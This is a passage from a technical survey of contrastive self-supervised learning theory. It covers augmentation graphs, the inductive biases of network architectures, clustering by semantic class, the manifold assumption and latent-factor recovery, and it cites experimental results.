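| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The useless encoder identifies the input from the signs and assigns it an arbitrary point. The linear encoder has the highest loss in the table, but its features are nearly perfect for the task.

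The graph theory explains why. A feature's Laplacian eigenvalue is 1 minus the correlation between its values on two views of the same input. The first ten numbers do not change, so each has an eigenvalue of 0. Any other number becomes ±r, where r is the random factor. Its variance is E[r²] = 1/3 and its covariance between two views is (E[r])² = 1/4, so the correlation is 3/4 and the eigenvalue is 1/4. A linear encoder with ten features therefore gets its lowest loss by keeping exactly the first ten numbers, which are the ones that matter.

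A more flexible encoder can compute the sign of a shrunken number, which is the same in every view. This reduces the eigenvalue to 0, and every other function of the 50 signs also has eigenvalue 0. There are 2^50 (about 10^15) independent functions of this kind, and the loss does not favour the useful ones.

The results for the two-layer network show that the training procedure matters too. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, left the loss almost unchanged but raised accuracy by 15 points. Across ten runs, the margin of error on each accuracy was four to five points.

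Saunshi and colleagues prove an error bound for linear encoders that holds even when different inputs share no augmented views. If the label is one of the k relevant numbers, the error is at most 32k times the difference between the encoder's spectral loss and that of the best linear encoder. The bound does not compare the encoder with more flexible ones that could reach a lower loss by using the signs.

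### The same augmentations with different networks

Saunshi and colleagues tested whether this happens with real images by training three architectures on CIFAR-10. They used a ResNet-18, a vision transformer (ViT), which splits the image into patches and combines them by attention, and an MLP-Mixer, which combines patches with fully connected layers.

In one experiment, Saunshi and colleagues forced the views to be disjoint by overwriting 16 pixels of each view with a code computed from its source image. The code worked like a serial number, identical in all views of one image. The ViT and the MLP-Mixer reached much lower contrastive losses than the ResNet, but their features gave accuracy close to guessing. The ResNet remained accurate even though its loss was far from the minimum. The researchers measured these losses on unseen images, so overfitting to the training set does not explain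 the difference.

A plausible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that a ResNet applies the same small filters across the whole image and then averages over positions, making it hard for the network to read a code from particular pixels. Convolution does not block every shortcut, since SimCLR's ResNet-50 learned poor features when cropping was its only augmentation.

Saunshi and colleagues found similar differences in text. They trained three encoders from scratch on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, averages one learned vector per word and ignores word order. The other two, a GRU (a recurrent network) and a small transformer, use word order.

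| Augmentation | Bag of words | GRU | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 30% of the words | Good | Good | Poor |
| Drop 30% and shuffle the rest | Good | Good | Better, but still behind |
| First or second half of the text | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Either half or the full text | Good | Good | Good |

The bag-of-words model reached about 90% accuracy with every augmentation, despite a somewhat higher contrastive loss. The last row is hard to explain by overlap. Including the full text as a possible view makes two articles less likely to share a view, yet it restored the accuracy of both more flexible models. It also makes the training inputs more like the complete articles used in the test, but this may not explain the improvement, because the results barely changed when Saunshi and colleagues averaged the features over augmented views instead of using complete articles.

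They also trained encoders with only two features, to plot them. The transformer gave all the views of an article almost identical features, but articles from all four topics were spread over the plot in the same way. Its features were invariant to the augmentations but did not distinguish the topics, as would be true of a shuffled encoder.

### What a limited network can separate

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, extended the augmentation graph theory to include the architecture. The graph may contain very many disconnected pieces, but an encoder can only use the divisions it can compute. In the cube example, a linear encoder cannot separate inputs that differ only in the 40 irrelevant numbers without also separating views of the same input.

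To make this precise, they consider a cluster S and any function g that the encoder can compute when followed by a linear classifier:

$$Q_S(g)=\frac{E\big[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\big]}{E\big[(g(x)-g(x'))^2\big]}.$$

The numerator averages over positive pairs within the cluster, and the denominator over independent views from it. If g splits the cluster without separating any positive pair, Q is 0. HaoChen and Ma require Q to be at least β for every g. They also require the encoder to be able to output which cluster a view belongs to. They call clusters that satisfy both conditions minimal implementable clusters, because the network can identify them but can't split them further without separating positive pairs.

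Suppose there are m such clusters, each lying within one class, and the encoder has m features. Let α be the chance that a positive pair falls in two different clusters, and let P_min and P_max be the shares of views in the smallest and largest clusters. After training to the lowest loss available to that architecture, some linear classifier has an expected squared error of at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-\alpha}.$$

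With ten equal clusters, α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the bound is about 0.01. If a cluster's views were disjoint, an unrestricted encoder could split the cluster cleanly, so β would be 0 and the bound would give no guarantee.

A more general version of the theorem covers the cube example. If each input has 50 numbers, ten of them relevant, and the label is one of those ten, a linear encoder needs only ten features to classify perfectly. An unrestricted encoder can reach the lowest loss with as many as 2^49 features and still be useless. The choice between two kinds of neural network can also matter. HaoChen and Ma describe inputs of d numbers in which a short pattern of s numbers, at an unknown position, determines the label. A convolutional network succeeds with 2^s features, while a fully connected one can fail with any number below d × 2^(s−1). For d = 1,000 and s = 3, those numbers are 8 and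 4,000.

Using fewer features also reduces the need for labels. In both HaoChen and Ma's bound and the earlier one by HaoChen and colleagues, the labelling error falls as 1/√n and usually grows with the number of features.

One of their examples shows how demanding the conditions can be. The encoders' features cannot change quickly with the input, so disconnected pieces that are close together get similar features. With ten groups of images and ten classes, the bound on the squared error falls below 0.5 only if each group is about 90 times narrower than the gap between groups. Photographs of one class vary far more than that, at least when compared pixel by pixel.

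HaoChen and Ma also looked for such limits in real networks. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 to produce m uncorrelated features that changed as little as possible between views, then measured the average squared change on test images. This average would be about 2 for unrelated views.

| Features (m) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
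| 30 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.340 | 0.389 |

They interpret the increase as evidence that the networks can divide the images cleanly into about ten groups but not 300. The increase is weak evidence for this, because the average change over the m best features cannot fall as m increases, whatever the network. The size of the values is more informative, because even 300 features could score 0 if views were disjoint and the network unrestricted. But the values might also be above 0 because training missed a better solution, or found one that did not carry over to the test images.

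The theorem requires the number of features to match the number of clusters. HaoChen and Ma warn that if there are more features than clusters, a limited network may fill them with the wrong information and leave out some of the right information. Real encoders often have hundreds or thousands of features, so this is a significant gap between the theorem and practice.

### Extending the argument to SimCLR's loss

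HaoChen and Ma study a spectral loss, which is easier to analyse than SimCLR's loss. Parulekar, Collins and colleagues prove a similar result for InfoNCE, the family of losses that includes SimCLR's, in *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations* (2023). They restrict each of the encoder's d features to 1 or −1, so the encoder maps every image to a corner of a d-dimensional cube.

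Their main assumption is that images within a cluster are "intertwined", meaning that if the network can represent a function that separates two dogs, that function must also separate some photograph of a dog from one of its own augmented views. The dogs don't need to share any views. If the network can also place whole clusters evenly on the corners, the encoders with the lowest loss are exactly those that do so. This holds even with a single negative example per positive pair, provided the loss is sensitive enough to differences in similarity.

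In part of their proof, Parulekar and colleagues show why an even spread is best. They start with an encoder that never separates positive pairs, then flip one randomly chosen feature of each image with probability one half. This lowers the loss unless the images are already evenly spread. Repeating the step leads to the even distribution, which must therefore have the lowest loss.

They also prove that the restriction on the network is necessary. Without it, an encoder can minimise the loss and still leave every classifier, linear or not, with an error of at least 50% on some task.

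The theorem is exact, but it requires the clusters to be equally common and their number to be a multiple of 2^d. When no encoder can achieve the ideal arrangement, Parulekar and colleagues prove a weaker result that needs a number of negatives at least proportional to d × 2^d. For 128 features, d × 2^d is about 4 × 10^40, while SimCLR uses 8,190 negatives.

### Balancing invariance against complexity

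A real network usually prefers some functions without being strictly unable to compute others. Cabannes, Kiani and colleagues (2023), in *The SSL Interplay*, model this as a trade-off. Each possible feature has an agreement score t, which is the correlation between its values on two views of an image, and a complexity c, which measures how hard it is for the architecture to express. In the simplest case, pretraining keeps the features with the highest values of

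$$t - \lambda c,$$

where λ is the strength of the preference for simple functions.

Suppose three features have agreement scores of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5 and complexities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.125. If the encoder can keep only one and the augmentations stay the same, it keeps the most invariant feature when λ is below 1, the middle one when λ is between 1 and 2, and the simplest when λ is above 2.

Augmentation and architecture can also favour different properties of a feature. Cabannes and colleagues analyse idealised images of random black and white pixels. Cropping removes features that depend on pixels too far apart to fit in one crop, while a fully connected network favours features that depend on few pixels. Together, they favour features that depend on a few nearby pixels. A convolutional network can provide some of this preference for nearby pixels without cropping.

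The preference for simplicity is essential when a finite dataset leaves the graph in disconnected pieces, because the loss is the same whichever pieces the encoder uses as features. This preference merges the pieces by favouring functions that vary smoothly across them. Cabannes and colleagues' bound on the pretraining error grows without limit as λ approaches 0.

Their bound for the later task shows when a few labels are enough. After an initial stage, the error from fitting n labels falls roughly as 1/n, and the part caused by noisy labels is proportional to the effective number of features the task uses. Another term measures the error left over from pretraining, which more labels cannot remove. In a simulation with little pretraining data, the error levelled off even as they added more labels.

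A strong preference for simplicity does not help every task. On artificial data, increasing λ helped with a simple task that depended on changes the augmentations made, but reducing it helped with a more complex task that did not depend on them. The theory treats a network as a fixed set of functions combined linearly. This resembles some very wide networks but leaves out how ordinary networks learn new features during training.

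### Is near-overlap enough?

Defenders of the overlap account can cite another of Saunshi and colleagues' own results. With the full set of SimCLR augmentations, the ResNet, ViT and MLP-Mixer reached similar accuracy at similar losses. Larger differences appeared when the researchers removed cropping and flipping. On this reading, good augmentations explain most of the generalisation, and architecture matters mainly when the augmentations are weak.

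Views of different images may also not need to be identical to overlap. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* describes different cars as producing "quite similar views" of their tyres. A classifier trained to identify the source image could distinguish two tyres by a trace of paint, while a contrastive encoder might give them almost the same features. In their slides, Saunshi and colleagues describe the condition for linear encoders as overlap "in the view of" the available functions. The serial-number experiment fits this too. If the ResNet barely responds to the code, adding it hardly changes how similar the network's features are for views of different images.

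However, the network that identified the source of 99.5% of views was also a ResNet-18. This architecture can therefore separate images of the same class, at least in the training set, so contrastive training must not use every distinction the network could make. Near-overlap must then mean that training tends to give two views similar features, which is harder to define than a limit on what the network can compute. The theories of HaoChen and Ma and of Parulekar and colleagues mostly address such limits.

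Saunshi and colleagues also showed that a low contrastive loss, even with strong augmentations and a convolutional network, is not enough to explain why the features are useful. They trained a slightly modified ResNet with the full set of SimCLR augmentations, but subtracted the average features of each class before computing the loss, which removed the incentive to separate the classes. The resulting encoder had a low loss but poor accuracy. This training used labels to make the features worse, so ordinary training would be unlikely to find the same solution.

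Later work supports a role for both architecture and augmentation. *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) derives the augmentations needed to learn a chosen representation. These differ recognisably between architectures, so no augmentation is best for every network. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a ResNet-18 outperformed a ViT and a plain fully connected network on CIFAR-10 under every set of augmentations tested, and that architecture mattered most when augmentation was poor. This weakens the claim that strong augmentations make architecture irrelevant, but does not rule out the near-overlap explanation, because a ResNet might give similar views more similar features. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change how similar the views of different images are to a given network while keeping the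 matching task equally difficult.

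## Why do features group by semantic class when no labels were given?

If overlapping views or the network's inductive biases bring photographs of different dogs together, the grouping should build up during training and be stronger for real classes than for arbitrary ones. Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) tested both predictions in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained small residual networks with VICReg on CIFAR-100, which divides its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. The superclass "fish", for example, includes sharks, rays and trout.

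They looked for grouping at three levels: image, class and superclass. For the image level, they took 500 photographs, made 100 augmented versions of each, and trained a classifier to tell which photograph a version came from. By the end of training, a nearest-centroid classifier matched the training versions to their photographs almost perfectly. It also identified the class of about 41% of training images, compared with 1% for guessing.

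The features grouped by image first. After 100 of the 1,000 passes through the data, the nearest-centroid classifier was already at least 90% as accurate as a linear classifier at identifying the source image, which means that the versions of each photograph formed compact groups. For classes, this ratio kept rising for much longer and ended at about 75%. Linear accuracy on classes and superclasses also rose throughout training, although VICReg trains the network only to make versions of the same image agree. Ben-Shaul and colleagues found similar patterns with SimCLR, on CIFAR-10, and on photographs of 101 kinds of food.

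Deeper layers generally separated both classes and superclasses better, and this advantage grew during training. Superclass separation gained relatively more in the deepest layers, while a layer slightly before the last separated the 100 original classes best.

A supervised network grouped its training images by class perfectly, but its nearest-centroid accuracy on new images was slightly below the VICReg encoder's. VICReg's lead is less impressive because the supervised network was trained without augmentation, and adding it raised the network's test accuracy considerably.

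### Semantic labels against arbitrary ones

To show that features favour real classes, an experiment needs arbitrary labels to compare with the real classes. Ben-Shaul and colleagues produced these by training a separate ResNet-18 on the true labels and saving its predictions at several stages. Before training, the network's random weights give each image an arbitrary but fixed label. By the end, its predictions are close to the true classes, and the stages in between give labels of intermediate randomness. Shuffled labels would not work here because they give no rule for labelling a new image.

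They then fitted a linear classifier to the VICReg features for each set of labels. As pretraining went on, accuracy rose for the nearly semantic labels and hardly changed for the most arbitrary ones. The CDNV also fell for semantic labels relative to arbitrary ones. The ratio between the two kinds of within-class variance stayed about the same, so this fall was entirely due to the means of the semantic classes moving further apart.

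The arbitrary labels came from an untrained network, which tends to give similar images similar outputs, so they still follow some visual pattern. The features favoured semantic classes even over these labels. But the network may also use some labels far more than others, and unequal class sizes make accuracies harder to compare.

Labels produced by a vision transformer were harder to recover than those produced by a ResNet at every stage except the end, where both sets were close to the true classes. The VICReg encoder was convolutional, like the ResNet, so Ben-Shaul and colleagues suggest that its architecture influenced which labels were easy to recover from its features.

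### Which part of the loss is responsible?

VICReg's loss has an invariance term, which compares two views of an image, and two regularisation terms, variance and covariance. The invariance term improved little over training, but the regularisation loss kept falling, and class accuracy rose as it fell.

Ben-Shaul and colleagues then changed the weight on the variance part of the regularisation while holding the invariance weight at 25. Accuracy was much lower with a variance weight of 5 than with the standard 25, but about the same with a weight of 100, even though the views of each image were then considerably further apart. They conclude that regularisation plays a key role in grouping images by class, but say it remains unclear how.

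Regularisation can't be enough on its own, because features that vary randomly and independently from image to image would satisfy it just as well. The augmentation graph suggests that regularisation may force the encoder to find more uncorrelated features, while the invariance term favours ones that change little between views. The invariance term could then stay flat and still be essential, because it would keep the encoder from adding features that differ between views. The experiment doesn't test this, since all three settings kept the invariance term.

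### Classes are clearest before the projection head

*Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* (Weng, An and colleagues, 2025) used standard clustering measures to compare the encoder's features with the projection head's output. For most methods on CIFAR-10, the encoder's features formed better and more stable clusters. The main exceptions were BYOL, which predicts one view's features from another's, and SwAV, which assigns images to clusters as part of its loss. On CIFAR-100, the encoder's clusters improved throughout training with SimCLR, VICReg and SwAV, while the projection head's got worse in the later stages.

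The clusters were often finer than the classes. In two-dimensional plots of CIFAR-10 features, images of birds formed several groups, including one of cassowaries and one of ostriches. Images of horses formed separate groups for whole animals, heads, and horses with riders. Such plots can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but the pattern is consistent with the large variation within classes that Luthra and colleagues measured, and with versions of the graph theory in which a class may contain many clusters.

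Weng and colleagues used these clusters to improve training with a method called ReSA. It spreads each view's target over several images in the batch, according to how similar the encoder's own features are, instead of using a single correct match. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a classifier that uses the five nearest labelled neighbours rose from 53.2% with SimCLR to 66.8% with ReSA, and from 67.2% to 78.8% on the 20 superclasses. If the encoder's early groupings had mostly mixed images from different classes, reinforcing them would probably have lowered accuracy.

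### How close is the loss to a supervised one?

SimCLR's loss pushes apart images of the same class, which should work against this grouping. Luthra, Yang and Galanti argue that the effect is small because most of the other images in a batch belong to different classes. They compare the usual loss with a supervised version that leaves out comparisons between images of the same class. This version doesn't push those images apart, but it doesn't pull them together either.

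Take one view of an image, with features z, and let z⁺ be the features of another view of the same image. Let D be the sum of exp(sim(z, z′)) over the views z′ of all images from other classes, and S the same sum over the other images of its own class. The two losses for this pair are

$$\ell_{\text{label-free}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+))}{D+S},\qquad \ell_{\text{supervised}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+))}{D}.$$

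The label-free loss differs slightly from SimCLR's in leaving the matching view out of the denominator, and the temperature is 1. Subtracting gives

$$\ell_{\text{label-free}}-\ell_{\text{supervised}}=\log\left(1+\frac{S}{D}\right).$$

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so every term in the sums is between 1/e and e. Suppose there are N images in C equal classes of n images, with K views of each. Then S is at most Kn·e and D is at least K(N − n)/e, so

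$$\frac{S}{D}\le \frac{e^2\,n}{N-n}=\frac{e^2}{C-1}.$$

The gap between the two losses is therefore at least zero and at most log(1 + e²/(C − 1)). The derivation does not depend on the network, the data or the augmentations.

| Classes | Largest possible gap | Gap if all similarities are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

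At a temperature of 1, the best possible encoder has a loss only about 1 lower than an encoder that gives every image the same features. A gap of 0.07 is small compared with that range, but 0.60 is more than half of it. The bound is therefore of little use for broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, and is fairly weak for the 20 superclasses that Ben-Shaul and colleagues also saw emerge.

The bound is also very sensitive to temperature. Dividing the similarities by τ replaces e² with e^(2/τ). At τ = 0.1, the largest possible gap for 1,000 classes is about 13, while the loss can vary by only about 10.

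In experiments with different numbers of classes, the measured gap stayed within the bound. It shrank as the number of classes grew and widened slightly during training. Luthra, Yang and Galanti also trained one encoder on each loss and computed the supervised loss of both. The encoder trained without labels had a supervised loss fairly close to that of the encoder trained on it directly.

### What the supervised loss produces

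Luthra, Yang and Galanti work out which features minimise the supervised loss, assuming C classes of equal size, at least C − 1 features, and a network flexible enough to give any view any features. The best arrangement is then the neural collapse seen in ordinary supervised training, where all images of a class sit at a single point. One label per class would be enough to classify every training image. Images of a class end up together, even though nothing pulls them together, because the loss pushes them all away from the same images, those of the other classes, so the best position for one is also the best position for the rest.

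The label-free encoder doesn't reach this arrangement. Luthra, Yang and Galanti tested both kinds of encoder with 100 labelled images per class, classifying among all the classes in each dataset:

| Dataset | Classifier | Label-free training | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest-centroid | 85.3% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Nearest-centroid | 57.3% | 70.8% |
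| CIFAR-100 | Linear | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| mini-ImageNet | Nearest-centroid | 69.0% | 79.8% |
| mini-ImageNet | Linear | 72.9% | 81.3% |

The label-free features are clearly organised by class, but labels still helped a lot. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-centroid classifier made more than three times as many errors on the label-free features as on the features learned with labels. The bound on the loss gap is about eight times smaller for 100 classes than for 10, yet the gap in nearest-centroid accuracy was no smaller on the two datasets with 100 classes. Other differences between the datasets could hide an effect of class count, but a small gap in loss doesn't guarantee a small gap in accuracy.

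### The same bound holds for random labels

The derivation depends on the sizes of the classes but not on which images they contain. Shuffling CIFAR-100's labels would still leave 500 training images in each class, so the same encoder's loss would still be within 0.07 of the supervised loss for the shuffled labels. Luthra, Yang and Galanti point this out and present it as a strength, because a single encoder can then come close to the supervised loss for many tasks. But for the same reason, the bound can't explain why features group by real classes rather than random ones.

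Suppose an encoder sends each of 100 equal groups of training images to its own point, with all the points equally far apart. At a temperature of 1, its label-free loss is within 0.01 of the lowest possible. The loss is the same whether the groups are the real classes or 100 random selections, because the calculation depends only on the group sizes. If the network can produce both arrangements, the loss does not favour the real classes.

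At a temperature of 0.1, grouping the images this tightly would raise the loss by about 5 compared with spreading them evenly in 128 dimensions. This penalty strongly discourages full collapse, but it is the same for real and random groups.

The bound helps explain only how images of the same class can stay grouped under a loss that pushes them apart. When there are many classes and the temperature is high, this repulsion is a small part of the total, so the loss does little to prevent the images from grouping, though something else has to bring them together.

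Luthra, Yang and Galanti acknowledge a second weakness, which is that two losses can have nearly the same value for every encoder and still have very different minima. If a loss is almost flat across many arrangements, a difference of 0.01 can decide which is best. Here the minima must differ, since only the supervised loss favours complete collapse onto one set of classes.

### Do the two kinds of training learn similar features?

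Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) addressed this second weakness in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They trained pairs of encoders, one on each loss, with the same starting weights, batches and augmentations. They then computed the similarity between every pair of images under each encoder and measured how well the two patterns of similarity matched. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is 1 when the patterns are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

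After 1,000 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the CKA between the label-free encoder and the negatives-only supervised encoder was 0.87. The label-free encoder's CKA with an encoder trained on the usual supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, was only 0.043. The label-free and negatives-only encoders matched more closely with more classes and higher temperatures, as the theory predicts, but less closely when training continued for much longer. Their weights became very different even while their features remained similar.

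In this study, the difference in nearest-centroid accuracy between label-free and negatives-only training shrank with more classes. It was 6.1 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100, 3.1 on mini-ImageNet and 0.2 on Tiny-ImageNet. The pattern was less consistent with linear classifiers, where the largest difference was 7.3 points, on mini-ImageNet.

The accompanying theorem limits how far the two sets of similarities can drift apart. At each training step, the missing comparisons add a small difference, and earlier differences can grow. After T steps with learning rates η_t and batches of B images, the total difference is, with high probability, at most

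$$\exp\left(\frac{\sum_t\eta_t}{2\tau^2B}\right)\cdot\frac{\sum_t\eta_t}{\tau\sqrt B}\cdot\Delta,$$

where Δ limits how much the two losses can differ in the weight they give to the other images in a batch. It depends on the number of classes, the temperature, and how much the share of same-class images varies between batches. Luthra and colleagues put Δ at about 0.01 for 1,000 classes and batches of 512, but at a temperature of 1 their formula gives at least 1.7. Nearly all of this comes from the variation between batches, so adding still more classes would barely reduce it. They acknowledge that the whole bound can become useless after the first few passes in large-scale training. The theorem also applies gradient descent directly to the similarities, as if each could change freely, whereas a real network changes many of them together.

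The measured similarity is better evidence than the theorem, but it may be only weak evidence about semantic classes. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so in a batch of 1,024 only about five other images share the class of any given image. Negatives-only training therefore differs from label-free training only in dropping about 0.5% of the comparisons. Dropping a random 0.5% might have left the features just as similar. Shuffling the labels before the supervised run would test this. If the CKA stayed near 0.87, the match would show that the labels hardly affect this kind of training, not that label-free training finds the real classes.

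### What must break the tie

Luthra and colleagues found that one encoder can support several sets of classes, using colour, background, shape and size in synthetic images, so features don't have to group only by the real classes. But all four properties were used to generate the images. An encoder with 2,048 features has room for at most 2,048 perpendicular directions, while there are about 2^50,000 ways to divide 50,000 images into two groups. Pretraining has to select a tiny fraction of these divisions, and we need to explain what guides that selection.

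*Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) expresses this in terms of which features the encoder keeps and how strongly it amplifies them. A task is easy with few labels if its classes can be predicted from the most amplified features. In the simplest case, the encoder keeps r uncorrelated features with equal variance, and a linear function of them predicts a share b of the variation in a balanced two-class labelling. Averaged over the two classes, the directional CDNV is then

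$$\tilde V=\frac14\left(\frac1b-1\right).$$

Suppose r is 100. If the features predict 90% of the variation in a semantic labelling, the directional CDNV is about 0.03. For a random labelling of 50,000 images, 100 features chosen independently of it would predict only about 100/50,000, or 0.2%, of the variation. The directional CDNV would be about 125, and a few labels would be no help. The two labellings have the same class sizes, so the bound on the loss gap is still the same for both.

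The tie must therefore break when the encoder selects its features. Agreement between views alone can't break it, as the shuffled encoder showed, but overlapping views and the architecture can. Both favour labels that similar images tend to share. Whether "dog" or "lorry" is such a label depends on how the images are distributed, which neither the loss nor the network determines.

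## Does pretraining recover a structure that the data already has?

Photographs of dogs may already form a distinct group before any training, in which case pretraining only makes the group easier to find. On this account, real images occupy a tiny, orderly part of the space of all possible pixel patterns, and each class has its own region of that part. The regions are bent and folded, so a linear classifier cannot separate them in the raw pixels. Pretraining uses unlabelled images to unfold the regions, and a few labels are then enough to identify each one.

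### Clusters and curved surfaces

This idea predates self-supervised pretraining and comes from semi-supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from a few labelled and many unlabelled examples. The unlabelled examples can only help if the distribution of inputs gives information about their labels. One version of this link is the cluster assumption, which states that points in the same cluster are likely to have the same label. Rigollet credits it to Seeger in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*. Under this assumption, the boundary between two classes should run through regions that contain little data.

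*Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) points out that people use the name "manifold assumption" for two different claims about manifolds, which are curved surfaces with any number of dimensions. The weaker claim is that high-dimensional data lie near a low-dimensional manifold, which doesn't involve labels. The stronger one, from Belkin and colleagues, is that points close together along the manifold tend to have the same label. Learning from a few labels requires the stronger claim. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes how to use it, by finding a low-dimensional representation with the unlabelled data and then solving the simplified task with the labelled data. People use pretrained encoders in much the same way.

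Suppose one class lies on a circle of radius 1 and another on a circle of radius 2 with the same centre. Both class means are at the centre, so a nearest-centroid classifier is useless, and no straight line separates the circles. In the early 2000s, Belkin and Niyogi developed a method that can unfold such data. It joins every two points that are closer than some distance r, then looks for uncorrelated features u of fixed size that change as little as possible across the edges, which means minimising

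$$\sum_{\text{edges }(i,j)}(u_i-u_j)^2.$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. If r is large enough to link neighbours along each circle but smaller than the gap between the circles, the graph has two pieces, and the first two features are constant on each piece. These features map each circle to a single point, so one label per class is enough. Almost the same mathematics applies to the augmentation graph, whose edges depend on shared views instead of distance.

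If the circles touched, the graph would join them and the features would mix the classes. *Density-sensitive semisupervised inference* (2012) notes that the benefit of unlabelled data depends strongly on whether the cluster and manifold assumptions hold.

### How many dimensions do images have?

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe it. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between images. If T_j is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that image is

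$$\hat d=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

This works because the number of points within a given radius grows as the radius to the power d. In two dimensions, the second neighbour is typically about 65% further away than the first. In 30 dimensions it is only about 3% further, so the logarithms are small and the estimated dimension is large.

An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 pixel values, but Pope and colleagues estimate that the dataset has an intrinsic dimension of 26 to 43, depending on how many nearest neighbours the estimate uses. For CIFAR-10 they get 13 to 26, and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 7 to 13.

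These estimates may be far too low. Pope and colleagues tested the method on pictures of dogs from an image generator that takes 128 numbers as input. When all 128 varied freely, the estimate was between 20 and 32, about the same as when only 64 varied. Some inputs may have had little effect on the picture, but that wouldn't explain a second test, in which adding random noise with 256 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10 raised the estimate only from 13–21 to 20–28. The estimates are therefore more reliable for ranking datasets than for counting their dimensions.

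The ranking does predict how much data a network needs. Pope and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers from scratch to distinguish two dog breeds in generated images, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the image generator's inputs free to vary. The more inputs varied, the more labelled images the network needed to reach a given error. Changing the size of the images from 16 to 256 pixels across made little or no difference. On real datasets the order was mostly as expected, with some exceptions when there were few training images.

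Low dimension alone can't explain why pretraining reduces the number of labels needed. The number of examples needed to learn a boundary between two curved classes can grow exponentially with intrinsic dimension, and even a 26-dimensional cube has 67 million corners. The networks in these experiments were also trained from scratch, so low dimension helps with or without pretraining. In the SimCLRv2 comparison, with 1% of the labels, the pretrained network was more than twice as accurate as the one trained from scratch, although both learned from photographs with the same intrinsic dimension. Pretraining must also arrange the data so that a simple boundary can separate the classes.

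### Recovering the factors behind the data

A stronger version of this account says that pretraining recovers the variables that generated the data, such as an object's position and colour. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove that contrastive training can do this under certain assumptions. Each image is x = g(z), where z is a list of latent factors and g is an unknown function that never gives two different lists the same image. The factors are spread evenly over a sphere, which matches the common practice of scaling features to length 1. In a positive pair, the second image has factors z̃ with probability density

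$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\propto e^{\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z}.$$

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on a sphere. The second image usually has factors close to those of the first, and a larger κ keeps them closer. But the density is positive everywhere, so any point on the sphere is possible. Zimmermann and colleagues' proof relies on this property, called full support.

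Let h(z) = f(g(z)) be the features of the image with factors z. With very many negatives, the denominator of the contrastive loss becomes an average over the whole sphere. Up to a constant, the loss is then the cross-entropy between the true distribution of z̃ and a distribution proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ). Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. If τ = 1/κ, this means that

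$$h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)=z\cdot\tilde z.$$

Because any two points can form a positive pair, the equation holds over the whole sphere, so h preserves all distances. Only rotations and reflections map a sphere to itself this way. The encoder has therefore recovered the factors, up to a choice of axes.

The content–style theorem allows any smooth, invertible distortion of the content, including one that winds two classes into spirals. This theorem rules out such winding, so any boundary that is flat in terms of the factors is also flat in the features. A linear classifier then needs labels roughly in proportion to the number of factors, which might be ten even if the image has thousands of pixels. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a flat boundary exists. If none separates dogs from lorries in the latent space, none will separate them in the features.

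Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem with ten factors and a random neural network as g. A linear regression on the features predicted the factors with an R² of 0.994, compared with 0.67 for a regression on the raw data. R² stayed above 0.98 when the factors or pairs had a different distribution from the one the theorem assumes. It dropped sharply only when the factors varied less across the whole dataset than within a positive pair, because positive pairs were then indistinguishable from negatives.

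Rendered images gave less consistent results. The scenes showed an object under a spotlight, and ten factors set its position, rotation, colour and lighting.

| How positive pairs were made | Space of the features | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the factors | Box, like the true factors | 0.97 |
| Small changes to the factors | Unrestricted | 0.96 |
| Small changes to the factors | Sphere | 0.66 |
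| SimCLR's augmentations | Sphere | 0.46 |

The first two rows are close to the 0.99 that supervised training achieved. The setup in the last row is closest to how people train encoders in practice, and its features linearly predicted less than half of the variation in the factors. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning succeeds because it approximately inverts the process that generated the data, but in their own experiment the inversion was very approximate with standard augmentations.

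### Why distorted features cost more

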